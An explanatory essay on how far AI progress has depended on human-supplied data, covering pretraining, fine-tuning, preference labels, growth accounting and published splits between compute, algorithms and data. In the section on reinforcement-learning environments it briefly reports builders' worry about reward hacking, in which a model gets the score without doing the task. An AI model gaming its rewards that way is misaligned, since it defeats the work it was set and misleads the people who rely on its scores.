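# How Much AI Progress Has Depended on Human-Supplied Data

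## How AI systems are trained and where humans supply the data

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on examples instead of programming its abilities by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with an example and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its next output comes closer. Models have improved through more computing power, better algorithms, and more and better data. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed, partly because "data" covers very different things. Some is text people wrote for each other long before anyone trained a model on it, some is text developers paid experts to write, and a growing share comes from other models.

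A few terms recur throughout the subject. Tokens are the units of text a model reads, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. By a common rule of thumb,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

so a developer who doubles the text also doubles the computing bill.

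Most companies keep their training recipes private. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a rare exception that documents six models along with their training data and code. One model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule above.

### Collecting and filtering text

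Data collection begins with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. OpenAI and Anthropic both used Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, to train GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Both companies also run their own crawlers and obtain private collections from third parties, and Anthropic lists physical texts it acquired. The K2 Team lists more specific sources, including Wikipedia, the forums Stack Exchange and Hacker News, chat logs of Ubuntu users, court opinions, patents, proceedings of the European Parliament, scientific papers, old books and several large web crawls.

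Software does nearly all of the filtering. The K2 Team's pipeline identifies the language of each page and removes stray lines, personal information and duplicates. Three automatic classifiers then score each page for quality, and a page enters the top tier if any one of them rates it highly. About a seventh of the 6.75 trillion scored tokens reached that tier. People also read random samples of documents, which the team counts among its most valuable practices because it exposed many faults in the pipeline.

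Hardly any of the writers worked for an AI developer. Some, such as judges and patent lawyers, were paid by someone else to write the text for another purpose. Most forum contributors were paid nothing. Few of the writers can have expected a model to learn from their work, and the people who wrote the oldest books certainly did not. Website owners do have a way to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what automated visitors may copy. But a person who answers a question on someone else's forum doesn't control that file.

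Chatbot users are another source of data. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations and Codex coding sessions, subject to the user's settings and opt-outs. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions where the user sent feedback or otherwise allowed it. Users could learn that their data may be used for training by reading the settings.

The two companies published their summaries because the European Union's AI Act requires them to, with enforcement since 2 August 2026. The summaries give little detail. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades such documents, had found 80 of them and listed 46 models for which it could not find one. It gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both a D+ for usefulness. Companies report the amount of text on the official form only as a range, and both chose the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens". The summaries therefore show which kinds of data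 were used, but not in what proportions.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and it does this trillions of times. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 250,000 tokens in the larger K2 models. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token the writer actually used. Nobody has to label the text beforehand, because the writer has unintentionally supplied the right answer for each prediction.

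This stage uses most of the computing and gives the model most of its knowledge. Towards the end, developers often switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this step, which it calls mid-training.

Some training data is synthetic, meaning that a model generated or rewrote it. The K2 Team made roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data for pretraining. Much of it is worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, which the team generated with two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The team did not check most of these solutions. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would lose more than it gained.

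Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The research group Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early case, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Distillation overlaps with the use of synthetic data but does not require synthetic documents. DistilBERT learned from its teacher's predictions about ordinary text that people had written.

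### Demonstrations

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into a useful assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations with good replies. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the replies are scored. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, used 44.5 billion tokens of examples. It excluded instructions, user messages and tool output from the scoring, which left 27 billion tokens for the model to imitate.

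At first, people wrote the replies used to train models. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, describes early pipelines that relied heavily on carefully written human answers. Models now do much of this writing. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert links the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, since Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had not been reliable enough. The K2 Team reuses a large pool of conversations in which GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers.

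Human effort has moved to other tasks. Lambert points to writing prompts, which determine what topics the model practises, and to tasks at the edge of what models can do. An outline from the publisher Manning adds ground truth and evaluation design. People who do this work for a developer know its purpose and are paid. For example, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra.

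### Preference training

Preference training helps with qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can demonstrate. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks which is better, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually reduce this rating to a choice between the two answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct Preference Optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

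A preference label indicates only that one answer was preferred to the alternative shown with it. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong.

The labels come from several groups of people. Professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes hiring workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Chatbot users produce labels without pay when they are shown two replies and pick one. The company may use their choices to train a later model or only to compare versions, and users may not know which. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that Reddit members' upvotes can also serve as preference data.

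A model can also do the judging, which is called AI feedback. A developer can also build the pairs without a judge. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", asking again without that condition, and labeling the first poem as the better reply to the full request. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

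### Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores

For many tasks, a program can score a model's work, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. A training environment combines a simulated task of this kind with automatic scoring. The K2 Team's largest model trained in five domains, including web search and scientific reasoning. In each, the model acted in a setting such as a sandboxed computer or a conversation with a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the algorithm reinforced the actions that had worked.

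In reinforcement learning, the model generates all the attempts, but skilled people supply much of the rest: the task, the software environment in which it takes place and the scoring rule. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and startups that build environments, and concluded that creating tasks and environments has become a key bottleneck. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, and the use of office tasks, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, is now growing quickly. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task.

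People who build environments know what they are making and get paid for it, but the people whose work they build on don't always know they are contributing or get paid. For example, Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that the startup Mechanize builds difficult environments from real-world software systems, which other engineers wrote for ordinary use.

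The order of these stages varies. *Rufus-Air* runs six rounds of reinforcement learning, for skills from reasoning to web search, and uses human feedback only at the end, for open-ended qualities that no program can reliably check.

### Human-supplied and human-derived data, stock and flow

Human-supplied data means text, labels, ratings, demonstrations or tasks that people produced, whether or not for AI training. Human-derived data means data that a machine produced from human-supplied data, or from a model trained on it. The machine need not be a sophisticated one. The K2 Team ran a simple program over its best web pages that counted words and letters and appended questions with exact answers, such as how often the letter "g" occurs. Every answer follows from a page that a person wrote, though no person wrote the answer. (Davidson uses "human-derived" more loosely, for human-written posts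 and code as well.)

Whether data is human-supplied depends on its origin, not its usefulness. This distinction matters because the share of progress due to data can differ from the share due to people. If a model improves after training on machine-written solutions, the data caused the gain, but it takes further argument to say how much credit belongs to the people whose writing the machine was trained on.

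A stock is everything that exists at a given date, and a flow is what gets added each year. OpenAI dates its crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026. The first model to train on such an archive benefits from all thirteen years at once. Its successor can gain from better filtering of the same pages, but the only new human text is what people have published since. A developer can increase the flow by paying for more expert solutions next year, but no amount of money will produce more forum posts from 2015. Paid work also accumulates into a stock, such as the environments that companies have built over several years.

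### Quantity, quality and coverage

More data can help in different ways, and Davidson, in the same Forethought essay, borrows a division from Herbie Bradley to separate them.

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind the developer already holds, such as further Wikipedia articles.
- **Quality** is data that shows the same skills done better, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Filtering out bad pages also counts, since it raises the average.
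- **Coverage** is data on skills that the collection does not yet represent. Davidson's example is a recording of an expert building a financial model in Excel, where the earlier data held only finished spreadsheets.

All of these depend on what data the developer already has. A manual for a factory machine adds coverage to a collection that has no such manuals, but it adds only quantity to a collection that already has ten thousand of them.

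The table sorts five cases by these distinctions.

| Case | Origin | Stock or flow | What it adds | Pay and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer on a public forum | Human-supplied | Flow in the year of posting, stock afterwards | Quantity, or coverage if the topic is new | No pay; the writer had other readers in mind |
| A web page that passed a quality filter | Human-supplied text, machine selection | Mostly stock | Quality | Rarely any pay from the developer; the writer seldom knows |
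| A proof that a developer paid a mathematician to write | Human-supplied | Flow | Quality, or coverage in a neglected field | Pay and full knowledge |
| A textbook that a model wrote | Human-derived | Flow, at the speed of computers | Quantity; quality if it explains better than its sources | None for the people behind the sources |
| A game a program played against itself | Machine-made, from rules that people invented | Flow, at the speed of computers | Quantity, and quality as play improves | No person took part |

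Credit is hard to assign for a filtered page. A person wrote every word of it, but the improvement from filtering is the work of whoever built the filter, since the page was already in the archive.

The K2 Team used GPT-OSS-120B to rewrite Qwen3's solutions as study guides totaling 566 billion tokens, so the text is two models removed from any human author. The problems were also only partly human work, because software had generated more than 80% of them from templates or similar procedures.

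Self-play depends least on human data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered both chess and Go, began with random moves and learned from games against itself. People supplied the task by inventing the rules, but no human moves went into its training games. Reinforcement learning on a language model can look similar, because the model learns from its own attempts, which are scored automatically. But that model has already trained on trillions of tokens that people wrote, and its first attempts come from what it learned from that text.

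## What a share of progress can mean

A statement such as "data accounts for a third of AI progress" could mean three different things. The accounting share of an input is the part of a measured gain that accompanied growth in that input. Its marginal value is what one more unit would add now. Its necessity is what would be missing if the input had never existed. People often confuse these three, though they can differ greatly.

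For example, the neural network AlexNet learned to recognise objects in 2012 from about 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into categories. A later network, ResNet-50, learned from the same number and made far fewer mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided the improvement between better algorithms and more compute. Data got no share because the number of images had not grown. Zero is correct as an accounting share, but the data was still necessary, since neither network could have learned the categories without labelled photographs. The data's marginal value is low because, with roughly 1,300 pictures in each category, one more photograph of a familiar dog breed would hardly help.

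Which question matters depends on who is asking. A developer deciding how much to spend on data needs to know the marginal value of more data. Someone who argues that AI companies owe a debt to the people who wrote the internet is usually claiming that their writing was necessary. Most published percentages are accounting shares, calculated with a method from economics.

### Growth accounting and the residual

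An economy produces more when it has more workers and machines, and also when people find better ways to use them. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed a way to separate the two. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, sets it out from the formula

output = A × F(capital, labour),

where F describes how capital and labour combine and A stands for efficiency. In growth rates this becomes

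growth of A = growth of output − (capital's weight × growth of capital) − (labour's weight × growth of labour).

Each input's weight is its share of income, assuming that firms pay for an input what an extra unit of it adds to output. Economists can't observe A directly, so they infer it from the growth that remains after the subtraction, which they call the Solow residual.

In Hulten's figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996, output grew by 3.4% a year, capital by 3.7% and labour by 1.4%. With weights of about 35% and 65%, capital accounts for 1.3 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.9, which leaves a residual of 1.2. Hulten gives this residual as 35% of the growth in output and 52% of the growth in output per person, so people who agree on the residual can still quote very different shares.

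The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance". Hulten explains that it contains innovation, but also measurement errors, uncounted inputs and any mistakes in the formula.

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that most of the residual, the growth in output not explained by growth in inputs, was measurement error. In their first estimate for the United States from 1945 to 1965, inputs explained 52.4% of growth in output, leaving a residual of 1.60% a year. They then measured the inputs more carefully. For example, they used data on electric motors to estimate how heavily firms used their machines, instead of assuming that a machine always does the same amount of work. They also weighted hours of work by education, since employers paid male college graduates roughly four times as much as men with under five years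 of school. After all the corrections, inputs explained 96.7% of growth and the residual was 0.10% a year. The education adjustment alone reduced the residual from 0.58% to 0.10%.

Their result depends on the period. From 1953 to 1965 the corrected inputs explain 79.2%. Hulten reports that economists never reached a consensus, and official American statistics still attribute a good deal of growth to productivity. But it is clear enough that when an input improves in ways the count misses, the improvement ends up in the residual.

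This applies to training data because counting tokens ignores their quality, just as counting hours of work ignores who worked them. If a developer replaced five trillion tokens of advertising and duplicated pages with five trillion tokens of good explanations, the token count would stay the same, so the whole gain would be attributed to the residual.

Solow's method, which weights each input by its share of income, would also give the unpaid text in a web archive a weight of about zero, however much a model learned from it. Jorgenson and Griliches counted only market transactions and assigned any costless improvement to productivity.

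Some inputs are products of earlier progress. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, points out that capital and intermediate goods are also outputs, so the residual's share misstates what productivity contributed. Similarly, growth accounting would count machine-generated training text as more data, although building the model that generated it took algorithms, compute and a great deal of human writing.

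### Algorithmic progress as AI's residual

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive frontier AI. It puts annual growth at about 5 times for training compute in the most compute-intensive models and 2.5 times for datasets. Turning these rates into shares of progress requires knowing how much each input adds to capability.

Algorithms are harder still, because there is nothing to count. Researchers therefore usually infer algorithmic progress by subtraction, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain with an explicit comparison to Solow. The conventional model is

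C = A × T,

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Analysts measure C and T and calculate A as C/T.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this reasoning to the length of task that a model completes half the time. They estimated how fast that length was growing, worked out how fast compute alone would have had to grow to produce the same trend, and subtracted the actual growth in compute. The remainder was algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) makes a similar subtraction for the time people took to complete professional tasks with AI assistance, but its remainder also includes users getting better at working with AI, which is not algorithmic progress.

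Training data does not appear in the formula. If a developer trains on better text with the same compute, C rises, T stays the same, and the calculation attributes the gain to A. For this reason, Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. He writes of "software progress" instead, meaning the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, whether better algorithms or better data caused it. Much of the progress attributed to "algorithms" could therefore have come from solutions that human experts wrote as training data.

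Two measures express software progress in terms of compute. If a new method reaches any given capability with a fifth of the operations the old method needed, the compute efficiency gain is 5. Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the compute actually used, so a run of 10²⁴ operations with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴, which is the number of operations the old method would need to match it.

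The compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to a single improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it as follows:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure it again with the improvement added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the better score.
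4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Since GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. That doesn't make Toolformer as good as GPT-3 at everything, because a calculator doesn't help with most writing. Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much compute each improvement required, but not how much human labour. A method that needs a thousand annotators could look no more demanding by this measure than one that needs a few lines of code.

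Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that estimates of this kind for ImageNet could also vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy researchers choose. An old network can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so new algorithms seem to have saved little. But it might never reach a hard target, in which case new algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

Effective compute works best as a measure when an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Distillation may let a smaller model match its teacher with a tiny fraction of the compute, but a developer cannot expect the same proportional savings on its largest training run, because that would require a teacher more capable than any that exists yet.

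Algorithms and compute can also depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme alternative to the usual formula:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Here better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves C at 100. If T is 100, the same improvement raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Real models are less extreme, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that measured gains from algorithms depend strongly on the scale of compute. The formula C = A × T cannot represent that dependence.

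### Dividing a gain between inputs that help each other

When inputs make each other more effective, even perfect measurements don't determine how much of the progress is due to each. In an invented example, a model scores 10 points on a test. Training it on more text alone raises the score only to 14, because the model is too small to make much use of the extra text. Using more compute alone raises the score to 20. Doing both raises it to 40, a gain of 30 points.

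| | Text | Compute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when added first | 4 points (13%) | 10 points (33%) | 14 points (47%) |
| Gain when added last | 20 points (67%) | 26 points (87%) | 46 points (153%) |
| Shapley value | 12 points (40%) | 18 points (60%) | 30 points (100%) |

Text's share of the credit is 13% if the developer adds it first and 67% if the developer adds it last, and both numbers are correct. Of the 30 points, 16 appear only when both inputs are present. The added-first shares leave those 16 points out, so they sum to less than the total, while the added-last shares count them once for each input and sum to more.

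A Shapley decomposition averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs there are two orders, so text gets (4 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12 points and compute gets (10 + 26) ÷ 2 = 18. The shares add up to 100%, and nobody has to choose an order. The method gives each input half of the 16 joint points. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that 8 of those points belong to the text.

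The 40% also doesn't measure whether text is necessary or what its marginal value is. Subtracting the text's 12 points would give a score of 28, but without any text there would be no model. The table also doesn't show what adding still more text would do.

Erdil and Besiroglu used this method for ImageNet with three inputs, which gives six orders. Nobody had trained a network for every combination of old and new inputs, so they fitted a formula to published results and used its predictions. They measured data as the number of training images, which did not grow between AlexNet and ResNet-50. An input that does not grow contributes nothing in any of the six orders, so data received no share of the improvement.

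### A test of necessity: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

To find out whether an input is necessary, someone has to build the system without it. Nobody can do this fully with language models, but DeepMind came close with the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the original AlphaGo. One of its networks learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on the KGS Go Server, and picked the expert's move 57% of the time. The team then improved a copy of this network through games against earlier versions of itself, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Yet when AlphaGo searched possible continuations, the weaker network that imitated people was more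 useful. The team's explanation is that people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play had trained the copy to focus on the single best one. Human games were valuable in that system, which beat the European champion 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, likewise learned from self-play without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it trained for about three days, over 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

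The match shows that a program can reach superhuman strength without human games, but not how much difference their absence made, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a simpler search. For a closer comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to predict moves from the KGS games. This network started out stronger and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The team compared imitation alone with self-play alone, so this experiment did not test whether starting from human games would help self-play.

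AlphaGo Master offers some evidence on that question. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain its loss. At the least, self-play could match any lasting advantage Master got from them.

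Human Go games thus helped the 2016 program but turned out to be unnecessary soon afterwards. Whether human data is necessary depends on what methods people know. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned from self-play and reached only a weak amateur level, so an observer in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that strong play required human examples.

Several features of Go made the replacement possible. The rules are completely known, and DeepMind gave them to the program. This provided a perfect simulator, in which the program could work out the exact result of any move and play millions of games against itself. Every finished game also had a clear winner, which gave a reliable signal about which play had worked. People still had to choose scoring rules that a computer can always apply, because the usual human rules are ambiguous if a game stops before the players have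 settled their borders.

Mathematics and programming tasks with automatic scores can come close to these conditions. Advice to a patient does not, because no program can compute exactly how the patient will respond, and doctors may disagree about whether the outcome was good.

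## Published splits of progress between compute, algorithms and data

Language models have had no test like AlphaGo Zero, so published estimates of each input's share of progress are statistical. Researchers collect the results of many existing models, fit a formula relating performance to compute, data and release date, and calculate the shares from it. They can use only the recorded details of each model, usually its size, amount of training data and release date. Hardly anyone records how good the data was or who produced it.

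### Image classification

An early split comes from the ImageNet study by Erdil and Besiroglu. They fitted the results of 124 image-recognition models to a formula of the form

accuracy = f(compute, year) × g(images, year),

where f and g both lie between 0 and 1. Because the two terms multiply, a model with plenty of compute and too few images still does badly. Any improvement that came with the passing years, at the same compute and the same number of images, counts as algorithmic progress.

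Epoch AI summarizes the result as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The data share depends heavily on which models are compared. More images account for 15% of the gain from AlexNet to the much later ViT-e, but 28% of the gain to ViT-e from ResNeXt-101, which came between the two. The average over all eleven pairs in the paper is about 17%, even though two pairs contribute zeros because their number of images did not grow. For the later models in the sample, about 25% is a better summary than 10%.

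If researchers had corrected mislabelled pictures, the formula would have counted the gain as algorithmic progress. It also counts a photograph labelled by a person the same as one labelled by software.

### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. Their sample has about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They started from a known scaling law,

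loss = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where loss is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. They then let each parameter and each token count for more every year. If a 2020 model learns as much from one billion tokens as a 2015 model learned from four billion, its "effective data" is four times its actual data.

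Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They warn that they never observed an efficiency gain of that size directly. Their Shapley decomposition attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

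"Scaling" here includes text. The paper also reports a finer split, and the table gives four comparisons from that split. RNNs and LSTMs are older network designs that the transformer largely replaced.

| Comparison | More parameters | More text | More from each parameter | More from each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
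| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

Between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2, scaling accounts for 95% of the gain, and almost half of that was more text.

The last column is harder to interpret because a filter that removes spam and a training method that learns more from each page would both raise it, which the paper lists as a limitation. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for the view that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it makes each token more effective, so data need not become a bottleneck. That inference is weak because, if the column reflects better text, developers still need a supply of it. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since written for Epoch AI that the intervals around this part of the split are extremely wide, and that small changes to the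 fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain from tokens to parameters.

The overall rate of efficiency gains is also less certain than it first appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for gains of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the study's original interval. With updated data, the central estimate remained about 3 times a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times.

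### Growth in text counts as growth in compute

Later studies mostly treat compute as a single input. Because compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, any gain from more text counts as a gain from compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth rates of 5 times a year for compute and 2.5 times a year for datasets. At those rates, parameters need only double each year to account for the remaining growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, text would supply about 57% of the total growth in compute. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different sets of models. Developers can also raise the token count by training on the same pages several times, which adds compute but no new text.

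### One scale for many benchmarks

Any single test soon becomes too easy to measure progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Because many models took several of the same tests, the researchers could compare two models that had never taken the same one. They then related capability to compute:

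capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of everything else that went into the model. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Estimate k within families of models that share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough results, and their average k was 0.168.
2. Use that k to work out b for every model, and measure how fast b rises among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year.
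3. Convert this into compute. The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

Data has no separate share in the split. Extra text counts towards compute, while better text, synthetic text and preference labels count towards the same term as better algorithms.

The rate is very uncertain. Taking k from Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and taking it from Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across the three families, the range is 1 to 50. The main estimate excludes distilled models because they benefit from compute used on a teacher model, but Ho and colleagues could exclude only the ones they recognised as distilled. With distilled models included, the estimate is about 5 times a year.

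### The frontier and the models below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect is the gain all developers shared over time, and the developer effect is a particular company's lasting advantage. Because compute includes tokens, using ten times the text adds exactly 0.79, as does using ten times the parameters.

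Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained. Compute matters much more at the frontier, where it accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between those two models. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer advantages 0.3, while the unexplained remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less compute-efficient than other OpenAI models.

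The 88% deserves some caution because it is based on a 5,000-fold increase in compute between the two models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts compute growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year, or about 56-fold over the sample's two and a half years. The comparison starts from Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it uses an outsider's estimate of the compute for GPT-4.5. With 56-fold growth, the same regression would give compute a contribution of about 1.4, twice that of shared progress instead of four times. Compute would still be the largest source of gains, as it was when Mertens and colleagues left out all models with outside estimates of compute.

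The result reverses below the frontier. Among major developers, the smallest model to score at least 15% was initially Google's Flan-UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developer advantages contributed about equally to making up for the reduction in compute. When small developers are included, the compute needed to reach 15% fell about 8,000-fold.

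Better data could explain much of this, but the regression has no term for it. Mertens and colleagues say a developer effect may include high-quality datasets and teacher models. Microsoft has one of the largest developer effects, equivalent to about 60 times the compute of a small developer. It makes the Phi models, which Epoch AI's Ho cites as a good example of what synthetic data can do. Microsoft's large effect fits an explanation based on data, though better engineering would produce the same number.

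Demonstrations and preference labels mostly end up in the remainder. Few developers disclose how many tokens they used for fine-tuning, so the researchers assigned 770 models the token counts of their 211 base models. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base therefore have the same measured compute, even if experts wrote the examples for one and a model wrote them for the other.

The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers had no record of the compute this used. When they added ten such models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The omission matters more now because the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

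### Tenfold a year, or somewhere between 2 and 50

Ho reviewed these and other estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess is that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This is higher than most earlier estimates, partly because he allows for post-training, which they largely miss. If compute grows fivefold a year, tenfold software progress would supply about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The share would be 30% at the low end of his interval and 71% at the high end.

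Ho suspects that better data is the larger part of this progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between them, and he doubts that the differences in their designs could account for it. Beren Millidge makes a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), relying more on experience than on detailed evidence. But Ho is not fully convinced, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a few new designs save more compute in larger models, which could also explain the gain.

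Other researchers use much lower rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates into a rate equivalent to about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The rates are not fully comparable, because Tadepalli relies mainly on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Tadepalli also uses a figure from Whitfill and colleagues that attributes 46% of the growth in the length of tasks models can complete to software. That 46% also includes data.

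Studies of newer models are unlikely to settle the question soon. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 systems and found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. Without such estimates, nobody outside the companies can repeat these calculations for today's leading models.

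### How "mostly compute" and "mostly data" can both be true

The table shows where each estimate puts the different contributions of data, and how far it bears on the people behind them.

| Estimate | Share given to data | Where the other gains from data go | What it can say about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | More images: 0–28%, depending on the pair | Better images and labels count as algorithms | Nothing, since hand-sorted and machine-labelled images count alike |
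| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | More text: 0–47%, usually reported as part of scaling | Better text merges with algorithms that learn more from each token | A rough guide to the value of more human writing, so long as people wrote nearly all the text |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | None | More text counts as compute; better text and labels count as part of the recipe | Nothing |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | None | More text counts as compute; better data falls into period effects, developer effects or the remainder | Nothing, since expert and machine-written examples fall into the same terms |
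| Ho's best guess, 2026 | None, though he suspects data is the larger part of software progress | More text counts as compute; better data counts as software | Nothing |

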